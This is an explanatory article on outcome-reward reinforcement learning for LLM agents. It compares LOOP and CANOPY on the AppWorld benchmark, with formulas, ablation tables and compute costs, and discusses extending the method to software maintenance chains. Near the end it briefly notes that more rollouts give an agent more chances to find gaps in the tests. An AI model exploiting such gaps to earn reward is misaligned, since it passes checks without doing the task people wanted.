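AppWorld contains nine apps with 457 functions that an agent can call from Python code. In a typical task, a user has kept a note of who owes whom after a trip and wants the agent to settle the debts through a payment app. The agent has to look up how the functions work, find the note, match the names to contacts, and send or request each payment. It writes code, runs it, reads the output and continues. When it finishes, hidden tests check the final state of the apps, including, for example, whether each friend received the right request.

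Attempts averaged 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens in the CANOPY training run. That is long for a simulated errand, but less than a tenth of the 131,000 tokens in the SWE-bench setup that Zhang's survey cites.

### LOOP: six rollouts per task

Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, introduced LOOP, short for leave-one-out PPO. It replaces PPO's critic with the other rollouts of the same task. For $K$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage is

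$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

If one of six rollouts earns 1 and the others earn 0, LOOP gives the success an advantage of 1 and each failure −0.2. GRPO would give 2.24 and −0.45 because it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. LOOP takes about as much memory as fine-tuning a single model.

LOOP keeps PPO's limit on how far the model can move while it learns from one batch. If $\rho$ is the ratio between an action's probability now and its probability when the model produced it, training maximizes

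$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

Once $\rho$ has moved more than $\epsilon$ in the direction the advantage favors, the action stops contributing to the gradient. This lets the trainer use each batch for several updates. With only one update per batch, the limit never applies and LOOP becomes RLOO, an older method, as *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

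LOOP trained Qwen2.5-32B on 24 scenarios, each a set of three related tasks, for 42 hours on 16 H100 processors. The training set excluded the hardest tasks. Apple's published code runs six rollouts of each of 40 tasks per iteration for 200 iterations, or up to 48,000 rollouts.

The trained model solved 72.6% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 47.2% of its harder ones, which include apps absent from training. In early 2025, it beat OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, by nine percentage points. A system built around Claude Sonnet 4.6 has since reached 98% on both sets, though it works on a scenario's related tasks together and debugs its solutions during the test.

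LOOP's reward is only partly sparse. It comes at the end of the episode, but it is the share of tests passed, so an attempt that passes most tests scores higher than one that passes none.

### CANOPY: more attempts and fewer updates

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, make the stronger claim that an all-or-nothing reward is enough. They attribute the apparent ceiling on such training to two common problems in how it is done, signal starvation and policy drift. In signal starvation, small groups of attempts contain no success on the hardest tasks and so produce no gradient. In policy drift, repeated updates on a small set of tasks make the model's behavior too narrow to keep discovering better solutions.

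Against starvation, their method, CANOPY, keeps the hardest tasks and uses larger groups. To get a success in a share $\tau$ of the groups for a task with success rate $p$, a trainer needs a group size of about

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a 5% success rate and a target of 80%, this gives about 32 rollouts.

However, larger groups do not reduce the number of rollouts needed per success. At a success rate of 5%, 2,880 rollouts contain 144 successes on average, whatever the group size. If the trainer divides them into groups of 32, about 73 of the 90 groups are mixed, compared with about 121 of 360 for groups of eight. Larger groups help because most hard tasks then contribute to every update, and the update depends less on luck. Exactly one rollout succeeds in 83% of the mixed groups of eight, compared with 40% of the mixed groups of 32.

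To limit drift, CANOPY makes one update per batch, so the model never learns from rollouts that an earlier version produced. A small KL penalty discourages the model's token probabilities from moving far from those of the original model. The loss also weights every token equally, whereas averaging within each rollout first would give tokens in long rollouts less weight.

### What the 14B model achieved

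Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on all 90 AppWorld training tasks. They allowed 50 turns in training and up to 100 in testing.

| Model | Turn limit | Normal tasks, average | Normal tasks, solved at least once in four | Harder tasks, average | Harder tasks, solved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 32.4% | 58.9% | 19.7% | 37.7% |
| CANOPY | 50 | 79.5% | 89.2% | 54.6% | 67.7% |
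| CANOPY | 100 | 83.2% | 93.5% | 66.1% | 82.5% |

A single run on the public leaderboard scored 86.9% and 67.6%, which put the model in first place in February 2026. The original model solved 22.8% of the normal tasks with 50 turns and 32.4% with 100, so the higher turn limit was not the main source of the gain. Pu and colleagues also conclude that training added abilities that the original model would not show even if it were resampled. Four attempts per task are too few to establish that, but the model clearly became more reliable.

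The rewards carried at most one bit per 13,400 tokens, so the information limit did not prevent a large improvement here.

To find out which choices mattered, the researchers retrained the model with one setting changed at a time.

| Change | Normal tasks solved | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | – |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7% | −1.8 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 74.1% | −5.4 |
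| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% | −6.0 |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% | −7.0 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | −16.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | −17.4 |

Partial credit brought no benefit with groups of 32, which is the result most relevant to the case for training on final outcomes alone. Each version had only one training run, so the small difference does not show that partial credit is harmful.

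The two largest effects are harder to interpret. The run with groups of eight used a quarter as many rollouts, so part of its loss may come from less training. Pu and colleagues say the most important remaining check on their central claim is a comparison with equal compute. The run with two updates per batch also made twice as many updates, each averaged over half as many rollouts. LOOP makes more than one update per batch and still reached 72.6%, so reusing rollouts cannot always be as damaging as this result suggests.

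Server reliability had a larger effect than any of these settings. Similar runs stalled at about 47% before the researchers stabilized the AppWorld servers and reached 73–74% afterwards. CANOPY drops a rollout from its group if the server caused the failure, but scores it zero if the agent did, for instance by writing an infinite loop. Pu and colleagues did not record how many rollouts they dropped.

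### Software repair and contrary results

The same approach worked on real code. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 single issues from projects that do not appear in SWE-bench Verified. With groups of 16 and a limit of 80 turns, its score on that benchmark rose from 31.3% to 47.9%. This shows that a model can learn software repair from final outcomes, but partial credit or step rewards might still help, since they didn't compare this run with either. The reward was slightly more detailed than pass or fail, because an attempt with no usable patch received −0.2 instead of zero. A group with no successes could therefore still produce a gradient.

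Other runs with final rewards have done worse. In the SPROUT experiments by Liu and colleagues, standard GRPO raised one benchmark score and lowered two. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) built 1,170 long command-line tasks with known correct intermediate states, so a program can score progress after every turn. With groups of 24, training on the final reward alone left a 9-billion-parameter model's average test score at 0.25, while adding progress rewards raised it to 0.29. The test had only 18 tasks, so the difference could be due to chance. An untrained 27-billion-parameter model completed only about 3% of the training tasks, so the result fits the idea that large groups help less when success is very rare.

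Larger groups also do not show which steps deserve credit. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) compared groups of 4, 8 and 10 in a simulated household. A method with more carefully calibrated step credit outperformed an existing step-credit method at every size. These groups were all much smaller than CANOPY's, so the result does not directly contradict Pu and colleagues.

### Few tasks or few rollouts?

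"Sample efficiency" can mean that a model learns from few distinct tasks or from few rollouts. A model that learns from few tasks may still need many rollouts, because a trainer can run the same task thousands of times.

| Training run | Distinct tasks | Group size | Rollouts in total | Rollouts per distinct task | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP, AppWorld | 72 | 6 | up to 48,000 | up to 667 | 672 |
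| CANOPY, AppWorld | 90 | 32 | 259,200 | 2,880 | about 2,690 |
| CANOPY, software repair | 5,639 | 16 | about 266,000 | about 47 | not reported |

Both systems learned AppWorld from very few tasks. LOOP used far fewer rollouts than CANOPY, but its run was still large. CANOPY's two runs used almost the same number of rollouts, although one had 63 times as many tasks as the other. Pu and colleagues say that their method is minimal in its number of parts, not in its compute.

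Learning from few tasks would be valuable for chains because realistic ones are hard to build. But AppWorld is unusually well suited to this because its training and test tasks share most of their apps, and habits such as reading the documentation help across tasks. At 50 turns, CANOPY scored 25 points lower on the harder test set, which includes unfamiliar apps. Software projects differ more from one another, so a model might learn less from 90 chains than from 90 AppWorld tasks.

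The number of rollouts is the greater problem. At the prices in the SWE-Milestone tests, 259,200 whole chains would cost about $925,000 with MiniMax M2.5 and $22.9 million with Claude Opus 4.6. Adaptive sampling could reduce the number of rollouts somewhat. *Orchard* (2026) describes a trainer that stops sampling a task once it can form a group with the desired share of successes. This avoids unnecessary attempts at moderately difficult tasks, but it does not reduce the number of attempts needed to get a rare success.

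### What a maintenance chain would need

A low starting success rate is less of an obstacle for the strongest models than it first appears. Before training, Qwen3-14B solved 19.7% of the harder AppWorld tasks on average and 37.7% at least once in four attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had similar rates on the 69 chains of *Multi-step SWE*, completing 18.5% of its attempts and 32% of the chains at least once in four attempts. On SlopCodeBench, where none of the 15 models in the original tests completed a problem, the method would have no successes to start from. An agent must complete at least 5% of its attempts for about 80% of groups of 32 to contain both successes and failures. If stages are independent, this requires a pass rate of about 61% per stage in a six-stage chain and 81% in a 14-stage chain.

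Chains are also much longer than AppWorld tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 took 1,891 turns per chain on SWE-Milestone, 44 times CANOPY's average. Wei and colleagues derived an upper bound on gradient noise that grows in proportion to the number of actions, so the same number of rollouts might give a much less accurate update. Training would also take longer. CANOPY finished a training step in 28 minutes on average, while a chain in *Multi-step SWE* takes about six hours. At six hours each, 90 steps would take more than three weeks, even with enough machines to run every rollout at once. Yang and colleagues already report hundreds of sandbox-hours for a single batch of command-line tasks in the T1 experiments. The result is therefore more likely to hold for chains of a few short stages than for chains of 14 long ones.

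Resetting the environment should not add much compute. AppWorld's apps are simulated, so a reset mostly means restoring their data. A code chain needs a container with the project and its packages, but it can use the same container throughout. A server failure partway through a chain would waste more compute, because CANOPY's rule would discard the whole rollout.

The final check must also be more reliable for a chain than for a single task. To keep false failures below 5% over 14 stages, the tests can reject correct work at no more than about 0.4% of stages. They must also cover the behavior the trainer cares about, because more rollouts give the agent more chances to find a gap in the tests.

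The analogy is weakest for delayed effects. An AppWorld agent knows the whole request from the start, and nobody later asks it to extend the code it wrote. Early choices matter more in SlopCodeBench because Orlanski and colleagues removed candidate problems that did not meaningfully test design decisions. A final reward can in principle teach an agent to make those decisions well, but only if they change how often the chain succeeds.

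A trainer could test this before a full training run by saving two first-stage programs that pass the same tests but differ in design, continuing each one many times, and comparing how often the chain succeeds. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% would take about 290 continuations of each program.
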